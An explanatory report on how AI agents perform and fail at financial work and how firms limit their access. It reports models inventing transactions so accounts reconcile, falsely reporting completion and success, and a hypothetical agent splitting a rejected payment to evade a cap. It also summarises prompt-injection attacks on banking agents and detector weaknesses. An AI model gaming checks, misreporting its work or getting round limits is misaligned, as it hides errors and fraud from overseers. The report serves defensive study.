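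Checking that totals balance catches only some errors. In another of Rupawalla's tasks, agents had to divide $40,000 among three business partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, they paid out exactly $40,000 but gave one partner $165 too much and the other two too little. The agents had read about an unpaid debt assigned to the overpaid partner but left it out of the division.

Tools can also fail silently, by returning a wrong result that looks normal. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested what happens when a monitor attaches a warning to a suspect result. Many agents mentioned the warning, yet they still gave a wrong answer in 70.1 per cent of cases. Telling them they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2 per cent. When the surrounding software enforced the warning, wrong answers fell to 1.7 per cent across seven open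 models and 0.5 per cent across three leading ones.

Agents sometimes hide an error that would otherwise be visible. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied a personal-assistant system in daily use since March 2026, with more than 4,000 automated tests. In the most dangerous type of failure, the language model turned an error message into fluent, plausible text and delivered it to the user. A firm that estimates c from the errors its systems have rejected will therefore set it too high, because it doesn't count the silent errors.

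### Repeated runs and misleading averages

Language models can respond differently to the same task each time, so one successful test proves little. A measure called pass^k gives the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is 0.9. The difference matters to a bank because, although it handles each file only once, it repeatedly handles files of the same kind.

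An agent's repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, but not always. According to Zhao, 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data ended in all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs were independent. Rupawalla gave each model eight attempts at every task. On the 25 tasks without a simulated colleague, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 42 per cent of attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard for it, its pass^8, the share of tasks it completes in all eight attempts, would be 0.1 per cent. It was 24 per cent, or six tasks. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in a similar share of attempts, 38.5 per cent, but did not complete any task all eight times. A bank could consider giving Claude six kinds of work and Gemini none, although 25 tasks are too few to rank the models with confidence.

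Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task. They scored consistency from 0, for a task that succeeds half the time, to 1, for a task that always succeeds or always fails. Consistency remained low, and over 24 months overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose a great deal. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, because nobody reviews an autonomous system's failures before they take effect.

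Consistent results can still be wrong. Grok 4.7 charged the return fees twice in all eight attempts. Running each file twice and comparing the results exposes random errors, but it would have missed this one.

Average accuracy also depends on the mix of files in the test. Imagine an agent that gets 99 per cent of ordinary customer files right but only 60 per cent of those with several layers of ownership. If 5 per cent of the test files have layered ownership, the agent scores 97 per cent, and the bank expects about 300 wrong files in 10,000. In a corporate portfolio where 30 per cent of the files have layered ownership, the agent gets 1,270 in 10,000 wrong. Of those, 1,200 have layered ownership, which makes money laundering easier to hide.

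*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, separate results for each measure instead of one combined score, and minimum results that the firm sets before testing. To catch the problem in the example above, the bank would also need a separate minimum for each type of file.

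## Where do agents fail when tested on financial work?

In tests, agents are fairly good at finding stated figures and doing clearly defined calculations. They fail much more often when they have to combine several sources, apply a convention the instructions don't mention, or pass a result through several systems. The best scores have risen since 2025, but even the strongest agents still get many tasks wrong. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, because financial firms publish very little about their agents' mistakes.

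### A wealth manager's assistant

*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) tested an agent on 12 tasks that a wealth manager might give to an assistant. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and worked in a simulated office with a document store, a customer database, a chat service and a project tracker. Milsom filled these with invented records for five clients, and other language models played the agent's colleagues.

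In the simplest task, the agent had to subtract a client's debts from their assets and save a one-line note. Other tasks needed more calculation, such as working out capital gains by matching each sale to the oldest shares the client still held. In the hardest group, the agent also had to coordinate with other people, for example by comparing two calendars, confirming a meeting and saving the invitation.

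Each task had three to five checkpoints. A grading program recalculated the figures from the source files and checked the format and location of the agent's output. For the net worth note, the agent could earn one point for opening the right files, one for the right total and two for a correctly worded note in the client's folder. A language model graded only the chat messages. A task counted as solved if the agent passed every checkpoint.

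Milsom wrote two versions of each task, "high autonomy" and "low autonomy", which differed in how detailed the instructions were. The agent had the same tools in both. The high-autonomy version described the result and left most of the method open. The low-autonomy version named the sources, listed the steps, fixed the output format, and told the agent to read local copies of the files and not to make up data.

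| | Brief instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Checkpoints passed | 24 of 49 (49.0%) | 34 of 49 (69.4%) |
| Average number of steps | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average cost per task | $0.14 | $0.12 |

The improvement came from the tasks mainly about data and calculation, where the average share of checkpoints passed rose from about 57 to 82 per cent. In the three tasks that involved communication, the average share stayed at about 36 per cent. The agent often did the calculations correctly but then failed to send the message or close the ticket.

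One task resembles the ownership check in the furniture importer's review. The agent had to compare the beneficiaries' percentages in the customer database with those in a trust deed and list the differences. It passed 25 per cent of the checkpoints with brief instructions and 75 per cent with detailed ones.

Milsom concludes that arithmetic limits these agents less than finding the right files and delivering the result. The failures are consistent with this, but the comparison can't show which part of the detailed instructions helped. Pointing the agent to local copies let it skip some of the logins it kept failing, which may have helped more than the list of steps. With only 12 tasks and one old model, the difference between two and four solved tasks could also be chance. A bank can still apply the lesson at little expense by giving an agent the written procedure that a new employee would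 get.

### Closing a company's books

At the end of each month, accountants reconcile a company's records with its bank statements and other evidence, correct any differences and finalize the figures. Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, tested whether models could do this for a real business. Penrose published its benchmark, AccountingBench, in summer 2025 (Lee, *AI In Accounting*). It uses one year of the business's finances (Public Accountant, *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*). Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so an uncorrected mistake stays in the books.

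The strongest models' balances were more than 95 per cent accurate in the early months, but accuracy fell below 85 per cent by the end of the year. When the accounts did not reconcile, models sometimes added unrelated or invented transactions until the check passed.

This habit is worse than an ordinary mistake because it destroys evidence. Suppose a company's ledger shows £86,500 in the bank and the bank statement shows £84,200. The missing £2,300 might be a duplicate payment to a supplier, or theft. An accountant would look for the cause. An agent that posts a made-up bank charge of £2,300 closes the month on time and passes the reconciliation check, but it removes the only sign that something was wrong.

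Models can also report figures that don't follow from their own work. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* describes FinBalance, a benchmark in which models must turn source documents into journal entries, add the entries up into a balance sheet and point out contradictions. The models' reported balance sheets differed considerably from the ones their entries would produce. A firm can avoid this problem by using ordinary accounting software to add up the entries, though the software would add up wrong entries too.

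*AuditBench* requires models to find errors in financial statements and match each one to the accounting standard it breaks. The test combines real financial tables with synthetic transactions. Models could detect errors when they had the transaction history, but they had trouble explaining them, citing the right standard and carrying out a complete audit. An auditor using such a model would get useful warnings but would still have to do the reasoning for the audit file.

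Recent scores on accounting tasks are higher. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tested 19 models for *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*, and none scored above 70 per cent. GPT-4, an older model, scored 19.8 per cent. The winner of a later round, reported in DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), scored below 85 per cent, missing about one task in six. DualEntry has a commercial interest in concluding that models need accounting software around them, but it is believable that scores are rising.

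These results don't show whether the drift Penrose found has gone away. APEX-Accounting, a set of 100 tasks from March 2026, covers reconciliations, financial statements, audit papers and tax. The model completes each task in a single turn, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*. A model could do very well on such tasks and still make a small error in January that makes the December accounts wrong.

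### Research for financial analysts

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, has run a benchmark called Finance Agent since 2025. Agents answer questions about public companies using the documents those companies file with the US securities regulator. A typical question is how Home Depot and Lowe's differ in the number of days they hold inventory.

The current version, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, gives the agent six tools: a company filings search, a web search, a program that downloads web pages, another that answers queries about those pages, a calculator and a history of share prices. Of the 927 questions, 450 are private test questions, and the agent has two hours for each of these. Vals AI runs every model three times and averages the results.

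Each answer has to pass a list of checks, and an answer that fails any of the "dealbreaker" checks gets no credit. By June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best score, 57.86 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.31 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 53.92. If only perfect answers count, every model scores below 46 per cent. For a bank, this stricter figure is the better guide to how often an analyst could use an answer without correcting it.

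Scores varied widely between kinds of work. The best scores were above 70 per cent for earnings analysis and for general questions about a company's business and figures. They fell to between 45 and 50 per cent when the agent had to reconcile numbers from several documents. No model scored above 23 per cent in financial modelling or in precedents.

Financial modelling includes estimating a company's value from its future cash flows. The agent has to take many figures from filings, project them over several years and convert the result into today's money, so a small early error affects every later step. In precedents tasks, the agent compares the prices buyers paid for similar companies. These tasks depend on conventions that the question may not state, such as adding exploration costs back to an oil company's earnings.

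Vals AI published one answer whose score depended on whether a company was treated as one health plan or several. The question was whether the US health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2025 or 2020. Insurers owe these rebates when they spend too small a share of premiums on care. The model answered that Centene owed nothing as a single plan, but that individual plans did owe rebates. It mentioned $87.5 million that a subsidiary had paid out in Missouri in 2025 and cited a news report. The answer received 60 per cent because the grading key required it to state that Centene owed no rebate in either year.

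Many managers would prefer the model's answer, so the score partly measures agreement with an assumption that the question did not state. That makes the test less fair but also realistic, since much financial work consists of following a firm's unwritten conventions.

The graders are three language models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so the graders could accept some answers that are plausible but wrong. Detailed checks reduce this risk because the graders only have to determine whether an answer contains a particular fact or number.

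Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI, uses longer tasks in its benchmark *APEX-Agents* (2026). Professionals first spent five to ten days on simulated projects, producing the files that such projects leave behind. The benchmark's 480 tasks start from those files and cover investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each would take an experienced person one or two hours. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the eight models tested, at 24.0 per cent on the first attempt.

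Investment banking seems to be especially hard for AI models. In an earlier Mercor test of four professional fields, including law and medicine, models scored lowest in investment banking. The best model scored 63.0 per cent in investment banking and 77.9 per cent in law (Mercor, 2025).

Mercor (2026) has since made APEX-Agents harder by moving some of the necessary information into emails, where the agent has to find it. It also changed the grading to deal with "scattergunning", in which a model offers several possible answers and one happens to be right. Such an answer can earn points in a test but is useless to a payments clerk who needs one account number.

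| Test | Date | Best score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent, first version | 2025 | 48.3% (o3) | Correct answers to analysts' questions |
| Finance Agent v1.1 | May 2026 | 64.4% (Claude Opus 4.7) | The same, with newer models |
| Finance Agent v2 | June 2026 | 57.9% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | Harder questions, with partial credit |
| APEX-Agents | January 2026 | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | Professional tasks passed at the first attempt |
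| DualEntry, later round | 2026 | Below 85% (Grok) | Separate accounting tasks |
| Rupawalla's simulated banks | 2026 | 42% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Attempts that succeeded, on 25 tasks |

The first Finance Agent score comes from The Decoder, which also reported that o3's answers cost $3.69 each on average. The second comes from Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*. Models improved by about 16 points in a year. The later drop to 57.9 per cent reflects harder questions and stricter grading, so readers who compare scores across versions could easily conclude, wrongly, that agents had got worse.

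A high score would not prove that an agent can do the whole job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed APEX-Agents and two similar tests and expected agents to become more useful as their scores rise. But they found the tasks too clearly defined and self-contained for high scores to imply full automation. Someone has already defined the problem and collected the relevant files, which can be most of the work in a bank.

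In April 2026, the University of Hong Kong gave ten trading agents $100,000 each, with the same tools and live market data. Trading profit is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Over a few months it depends a great deal on luck, and a firm can't tell from it whether an agent would keep to its risk limits in a bad week.

### How Epoch AI's models did on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do the jobs of its own staff. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

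In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models' work against the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65 per cent of the requirements. The researchers warn that this does not mean 65 per cent of the work is ready for automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and a person would still have to find and fix the errors. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it in that state.

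In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026). Again, none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82 per cent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of general benchmark results. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept to their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

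Epoch's tasks are more open-ended than most back-office work at a bank, and the models it tested did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. A payment repair has a right answer and a written procedure, so an agent should do better at it than at designing an experiment. Epoch also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Firms tend to automate this way in practice, handing over one narrow task and keeping the rest.

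Banks face a harder problem in other ways. Some of their customers forge documents, whereas nobody at Epoch was trying to deceive the models. A bank may also send a wrong payment before anyone reads the file, while a weak research report goes to an editor first.

In one of Epoch's examples, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with the limit on the models' output set too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then treated these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. An agent doing compliance work could make a similar mistake. If a sanctions screening service timed out for 22 per cent of a bank's customers, the agent could report an unusually low number of matches, which would look like good news.

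Epoch's results are therefore better evidence about the kinds of mistake agents make than about how often a bank's agents would make them.

### Kinds of failure, and which have become rarer

A firm cannot tell from an average score which control it needs, because a misread document calls for a different remedy from an unauthorized payment. The examples in this table come from the tests above, except those for the last two kinds of failure, which are hypothetical.

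| Failure | Example | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data retrieved | Milsom's agent requested a client's file and received a login page | Comparing the data with the source |
| Rule misapplied | The same agent counted part of an estate twice when it applied tax bands | Recalculating in ordinary code |
| Step skipped | It worked on a client's total assets without opening the three files that listed them | A list of the files that the agent opened |
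| Invented entry | A model added a transaction to make the accounts reconcile | Matching every entry to a document |
| False report of completion | A model reported a balance sheet that its own entries did not support | Checking the records, not the agent's message |
| Unauthorised action | Hypothetical: the importer's agent releases an account that it may only review | Access rights that block the action |
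| Failure to escalate | Hypothetical: the agent clears a possible sanctions match that it cannot resolve | Reviewing a sample of closed cases |

One failure often leads to another. When Milsom's agent could not open a file, it sometimes made up a ledger or a set of balances and carried on with the task. The made-up data was the visible mistake, but the agent had already failed to log in and had not asked for help. It made up data less often when it had detailed instructions, mainly because it found the real files. A firm that only told the agent not to invent data would not fix the earlier failures.

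Newer models are clearly better at retrieving data. In 2025, models scored at most 38 per cent on simple tasks such as extracting figures, according to The Decoder. A year later, the best scores on Vals AI's general questions were above 70 per cent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the questions changed and the earlier figure probably averages several models. But the improvement is large, even though the questions got harder.

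Models have also improved at clearly defined calculations. Milsom's old agent already solved the capital gains task, and newer models make heavy use of calculators and code. Vals AI compared two models on one valuation. Claude Opus 4.7 finished in 12 turns and passed most of the checks. GPT-5.4 Nano, a much smaller model, needed 34 turns and spent most of them on single calculations. Its figures were close, but not close enough to earn credit. A firm that chooses a cheaper model for routine work may therefore see different kinds of mistakes, not just slightly more of the same ones.

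Models from late 2026 still often misapply rules. In Rupawalla's simulated banks, for example, they charged fees twice. The low scores for precedents in Finance Agent are further evidence of this problem. Models will probably improve at applying rules more slowly than they did at retrieval, because a bank's own rules and exceptions don't appear in public training data. A bank can help by writing its rules more precisely or by putting the clearest ones into code.

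OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports some encouraging evidence on unauthorised actions. In a test on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra caused fewer unwanted outcomes than any of the other leading models tested, even without the additional safeguards that OpenAI's products normally use. OpenAI also found it more likely to respect limits set by the user or implied by the situation. These weren't banking tasks, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result. But most financial benchmarks grade the final answer and measure little of what else the agent did, which this test does measure. Resistance to instructions planted in documents is tested separately.

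Agents still falsely report success. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a new technique for training AI. The best result achieved 15 per cent of the gain from a technique that human researchers had discovered. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", sums up the models' own reports. Machine learning research differs greatly from bookkeeping, but in both the agent writes the summary that a busy supervisor reads first. A bank should take the status of a payment from the payment system, not from the agent's summary.

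It is harder to tell whether agents have become better at asking for help, because many tests give them no reason to do so. Vals AI gives no points for an unanswered question, and Epoch allowed no human help. Under such rules, an agent never scores lower by guessing than by stopping. An agent tuned for high scores may therefore finish cases when it should ask for help. A bank that compares agents by the number of cases they close could have the same problem.

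A more useful test for banks would include cases that nobody can resolve from the file, such as a sanctions match with no date of birth. It would give full marks for escalating these cases to a person with a clear explanation, and deduct marks for escalating easy ones, so that an agent could not do well by escalating everything. None of the tests described here covers a complete customer review, from the first document to the release of the account, although Milsom's trust task and Rupawalla's simulated banks each come close to covering parts of it.

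### Failures at financial firms

Little public information exists about agents failing at financial firms. The published accounts of agents at BNY, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs report no error rates and describe no losses caused by agents.

*Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) reports that bank executives and the US National Security Agency told Congress in November 2026 that rushed software repairs had caused recent outages. AI had found the flaws, and the banks made mistakes as they hurried to fix them because attackers might find them too. These confirmed outages are a real downside of AI progress for banks, but they were not failures of agents and don't show whether an agent can be trusted with a customer file.

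Much of the other evidence is anecdotal. Public Accountant quotes a complaint that AI is wrong "a dozen times in a page", and DualEntry warns of reconciliations that become slightly less accurate each month. These descriptions are consistent with the test results, but neither documents an event at a particular firm, with a date, an amount and a cause that an outsider could check.

Firms have several reasons not to publicize their agents' mistakes. When a reviewer catches a mistake, no customer suffers and the firm has nobody to notify. Publicizing one that gets through could invite lawsuits and show criminals which control is weak. Banks usually discuss their failures with supervisors in confidence. In money-laundering cases, the law often forbids banks to reveal that they have reported a customer, so there might be almost no public record of an agent wrongly closing an alert.

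Some firms may not know that an agent was responsible for an error. A bank that sends a payment to the wrong account is likely to record a processing error, and its error form may have no box for AI. If the agent came from a supplier, the bank may see only the wrong result. A customer who receives an apology for "a technical problem" has no way to find out more.

The silence is some evidence that agents have not caused very large failures. If an agent had emptied thousands of accounts or stopped a big bank's payments for a day, customers would have noticed, and journalists and regulators would have asked why. The silence is much weaker evidence against small errors, such as a risk rating one level too low or a wrongly cleared sanctions match. Those can stay in a bank's files for years, until an auditor or a criminal investigation uncovers them.

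## How can an agent's access and actions be limited?

The most dependable limits on an agent are outside the language model, in the software that holds a firm's records and moves its money. A payment system with a £10,000 limit will refuse a £12,000 payment whether the agent misread an invoice or a criminal tricked it. Models have become much harder to trick since 2024, but attackers still sometimes succeed. Every limit leaves gaps, so firms need several.

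### Hidden instructions

An agent that pays invoices has to read text written by outsiders. A language model receives the firm's instructions and the invoice text together, and it has no formal way to tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this by putting instructions in a document or message that the agent is supposed to treat as data. The attacker doesn't have to break into the firm's systems, because the agent already has access to them.

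*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test that many later studies use. Its simulated bank has 11 tools, 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and nine attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Across the bank and three other settings, one attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7 per cent of cases.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran the banking tasks on 13 models. They put the same hostile text either in the data a tool returned or in the tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does.

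| Model | Attacks that succeeded through returned data | Attacks that succeeded through the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.6% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 18.1% |
| Average of all 13 | 38.7% | 36.4% |

When a bank connects a tool from an outside supplier, it also gives the model the supplier's description of that tool. A bank that tested GPT-5.4 only on the documents the model reads would leave out these descriptions and conclude that the model was completely safe.

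A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent did very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the normal instructions, but the model often put off financial tasks whose details were incomplete. To get a more informative result, the researchers had to tell it to act without asking for clarification. Asking is often right at a bank, but an agent that asks has not necessarily recognised an attack.

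In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 31 simulated financial workflows, using prompt injection and attempts to argue the agent out of its rules. On average, attacks succeeded 6.7 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 50 per cent against Qwen3-Max. In payments and settlement, the rates were 8.9 and 41.1 per cent. Attacks on Qwen3-Max succeeded most often in insurance, at 65.2 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that insurance work leaves more room for discretion and urgent exceptions, while credit decisions tend to follow numerical thresholds.

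Attackers can also try more than once. In FinVault, at least one of the eight attack techniques worked on 26 per cent of the weak points tested for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 86 per cent for Qwen3-Max. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

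Newer models resist attacks much better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Gray Swan also runs public competitions, and by August 2026 the harms they tested included unintended financial transactions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and about 3 per cent succeeded. Gray Swan's Dziemian (2026) wrote that no model was immune. Even 2 per cent is too high for a system that can send money to strangers, because criminals can send as many invoices as they like.

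### Why detection is not enough

Some firms add a second model that looks for attacks. In FinVault, the best of three such detectors, LLaMA Guard 4, caught 61.1 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 29.9 per cent of legitimate requests. If ten of a bank's 10,000 incoming documents contained an attack, a detector with those rates would catch about six and flag nearly 3,000 harmless documents. Another detector, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, raised false alarms on 12.2 per cent of legitimate requests but caught only 22.1 per cent of attacks.

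Taking tools away works better. In one defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and loses access to the rest. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5 per cent. The defence works well when the task only requires reading and the attacker needs to change something. It can't help when the task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17 per cent of their cases. An agent that pays invoices, for example, has to keep the payment tool.

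The defence can also stop useful work. When Sakib and colleagues applied it to three models in the banking tasks, no attack succeeded through either route, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 64.6 to 27.1 per cent. Repeating the user's request to the model did not reduce the share of tasks completed, but attacks through tool descriptions still succeeded 54.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with no defence.

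### Identity and permissions

An agent should log in under its own account. If it uses an employee's login, it can do everything the employee can, and the firm can't switch it off without locking the employee out. A separate account also lets the payment system apply stricter rules to the agent than to staff, but it does not prevent the agent from misusing the account's access.

Setting up accounts limited to an agent's task takes work that firms are tempted to skip. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents they deployed for KYC checks on applicants for a US consumer credit product. The lender's access system was designed for employees with job descriptions and had no procedure for an agent with one narrow task, so the agents started with general service accounts that had far more permissions than any case required. Reviewers found permissions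 that nobody could justify, although no agent had misused them.

Giving an agent only the permissions its task needs limits the damage from mistakes and attacks. The agent reviewing the furniture importer, for example, needs to read the importer's file but not every customer's, and it doesn't need a tool that can run arbitrary database queries. Ideally, its access would end when the case closes. However, unusual cases fail more often under these limits, and somebody has to update the permissions whenever the workflow changes.

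Tighter permissions can also let a system handle more cases. Guda and colleagues calculate the maximum rate by dividing the number of calls each outside service allows in a given period by the number each case uses, then taking the smallest result. If a credit bureau accepts 600 calls an hour and each case needs two, the system can process at most 300 cases an hour. If an agent mistakenly makes ten calls per case, the maximum falls to 60.

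### Fixed rules and caps

Permissions determine which tools an agent can use, but not whether a particular payment makes sense. Ordinary code can check each payment before it goes through, for example by requiring that the supplier is on an approved list, that the bank details match the supplier's record, and that the amount matches a purchase order. The model can't override these rules. The tests of silent tool failures described earlier showed a similar difference between warning a model and enforcing the warning in software.

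Fixed rules miss anything the people who wrote them did not foresee, and they depend on accurate records. An agent that can both edit supplier records and pay suppliers could change the bank details and then pass a check against those records. Rules also block some legitimate payments, such as an urgent one to a new supplier, and someone has to deal with those.

A payment cap limits the loss from a mistake only if it applies to the total of related payments, not just to each one. Suppose a company's agent may pay up to £10,000 at a time. It accepts a fraudulent invoice for £48,000 as genuine and tries to pay it, but the payment system rejects the full amount. The agent then makes five payments of £9,600, and each one passes. This can happen without anyone telling the agent to evade the limit, because it might treat the rejection as an obstacle to finishing its task.

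| Limits in force | What happens to the five payments | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 per payment | All pass | £48,000 |
| Also £20,000 a day to each payee | Two pass each day until all five have gone | £19,200 on the first day, £48,000 by the third |
| Also £25,000 to each payee over 30 days | Two pass, and the rest fail | £19,200 |
| The same limits, but with five different payees | All pass | £48,000 |
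| Also £40,000 a day across all payees | Four pass on the first day | £38,400 on the first day |

The firm also has to count payments by all its agents together, or ten agents could each use the full allowance. If the system checks two payments at the same moment, both may pass because neither appears in the total yet. The system should therefore reserve the amount before it releases a payment.

Limits on totals still allow a single fraudulent payment of £9,000. Limits that are too low also stop legitimate work on busy days, such as the end of the month, when many invoices fall due.

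### Separating preparation from release

An agent that prepares payments does not need the password that releases them. A separate program can hold that password and release only payments that pass the fixed rules or that a person has approved. This restores part of the maker-checker rule, because a tricked agent can propose a bad payment but can't complete it alone.

Separating payment preparation from release gives much weaker protection if a second language model releases the payment after reading the same invoice, because an instruction hidden in the invoice may work on both models. The releasing program should instead receive only a few fixed fields, such as the payee, account number and amount, and compare them with records that the first agent can't change. Building and running the two parts separately costs more, and payments take longer.

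Delaying a payment gives a firm time to notice a mistake before the money leaves. A firm could hold payments to new payees for a day and release routine ones immediately. This would help if the real supplier phoned to ask why its bank details had changed, but not if nobody checked the held payments. Delays also annoy suppliers and are impossible where the firm has promised a customer an instant payment.

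A firm can also keep the old values of its own records so that it can reverse changes to them. As in the importer's review, this doesn't help with personal data that the agent has already sent outside the firm.

### Circuit breakers and Knight Capital

A circuit breaker automatically stops an agent when a measure such as the number of payments in an hour, or the share of payments the bank rejects, crosses a threshold. It limits the damage from a sudden fault but can miss a slow one, such as an agent overpaying one supplier by £50 a day.

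Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If a breaker halts the importer's review after the agent has restricted the account, the importer might miss its payroll. The firm has to decide in advance what state each unfinished case should return to and who will take it over.

The best-known case for automatic limits comes from ordinary trading software. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2013 order against the firm, a technician installing new code on the eight servers that sent out customers' orders missed one of them. New customer orders activated old code on that server, which kept sending orders to the market because it did not detect that those customer orders had already been filled. While processing 212 small customer orders, Knight's system made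 more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Staff could watch the positions on a monitoring screen, but it could not stop them from growing. In trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too.

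The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already required brokers to prevent this. Their systems must reject orders that would take the broker's or a customer's total exposure past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders whose price or size, individually or over a short period, suggests a mistake, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must control these checks directly. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

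The rule's approach suits agents well, although the rule covers brokers' access to markets rather than invoices or customer reviews, and Knight's software was not AI. It limits totals as well as single orders, which the payment example shows is necessary, and it applies those limits before an order goes out. It also works even when nobody knows why the software went wrong, which is useful when the software is a language model.

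### Trial runs

Before deploying an agent, a firm can give it real cases but block every action that would change something. The agent proposes a payment or a risk rating, staff handle the case as usual, and the firm compares the results. This exposes common mistakes at little risk, but staff still have to do all the work, and someone has to examine the differences.

A short trial provides little evidence about rare errors. If the agent makes no mistakes in 300 independent cases, the firm can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent, because an agent with a 1 per cent error rate would make no mistakes in 300 cases only about 5 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a mistake. Comparing the agent's work with staff decisions also assumes that the staff got those cases right.

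Trial runs can't show how other people would react to the agent's actions, and criminals may not attack until it controls real money. Trials may also miss installation faults like the one at Knight, where the new code worked on seven of the eight servers. A firm that changes the model or connects a new tool should repeat at least part of the trial.

### Limits in a live KYC system

Guda and colleagues show how several of these limits work together at a lender. Before adopting the agents, the lender handled about 100 applications a day using fixed rules and manual review, and a typical case took two to three days. In the new system, one agent coordinates four others that verify identity documents, fetch credit bureau data, check which bank transfer policy applies and decide whether the applicant needs extra checks.

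In Guda and colleagues' design, the language model never receives the applicant's documents. Other software extracts the fields that the decision requires and removes personal details or replaces them with codes. Every tool call then goes through one gate, which checks whether the agent may use the tool, whether the data may leave the lender's systems and whether the policy behind the call is current. If any check fails, the case goes to a person.

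One paper connects six threats to legal duties in the United States and the European Union. The threats are prompt injection, weak identity and authorisation, untraceable actions, misuse of tools, data processed in the wrong place, and policies that nothing enforces at the moment of action. US credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons that led to the decision. If a value planted in a document changes the outcome, the letter to the applicant gives the wrong reasons, and the lender may have broken the law even if no money was stolen.

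From this they derive five rules that every case must satisfy.

| Rule | Main legal reason | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every action carries the case number | The lender must be able to explain a refusal | An action bypasses the gate |
| Agents use only the tools allowed for their role | The EU's AI Act requires firms to use high-risk systems as instructed | An agent misuses an allowed tool |
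| Decisions use the current approved policy | Reasons must reflect the rules in force | Someone has labelled the wrong version as current |
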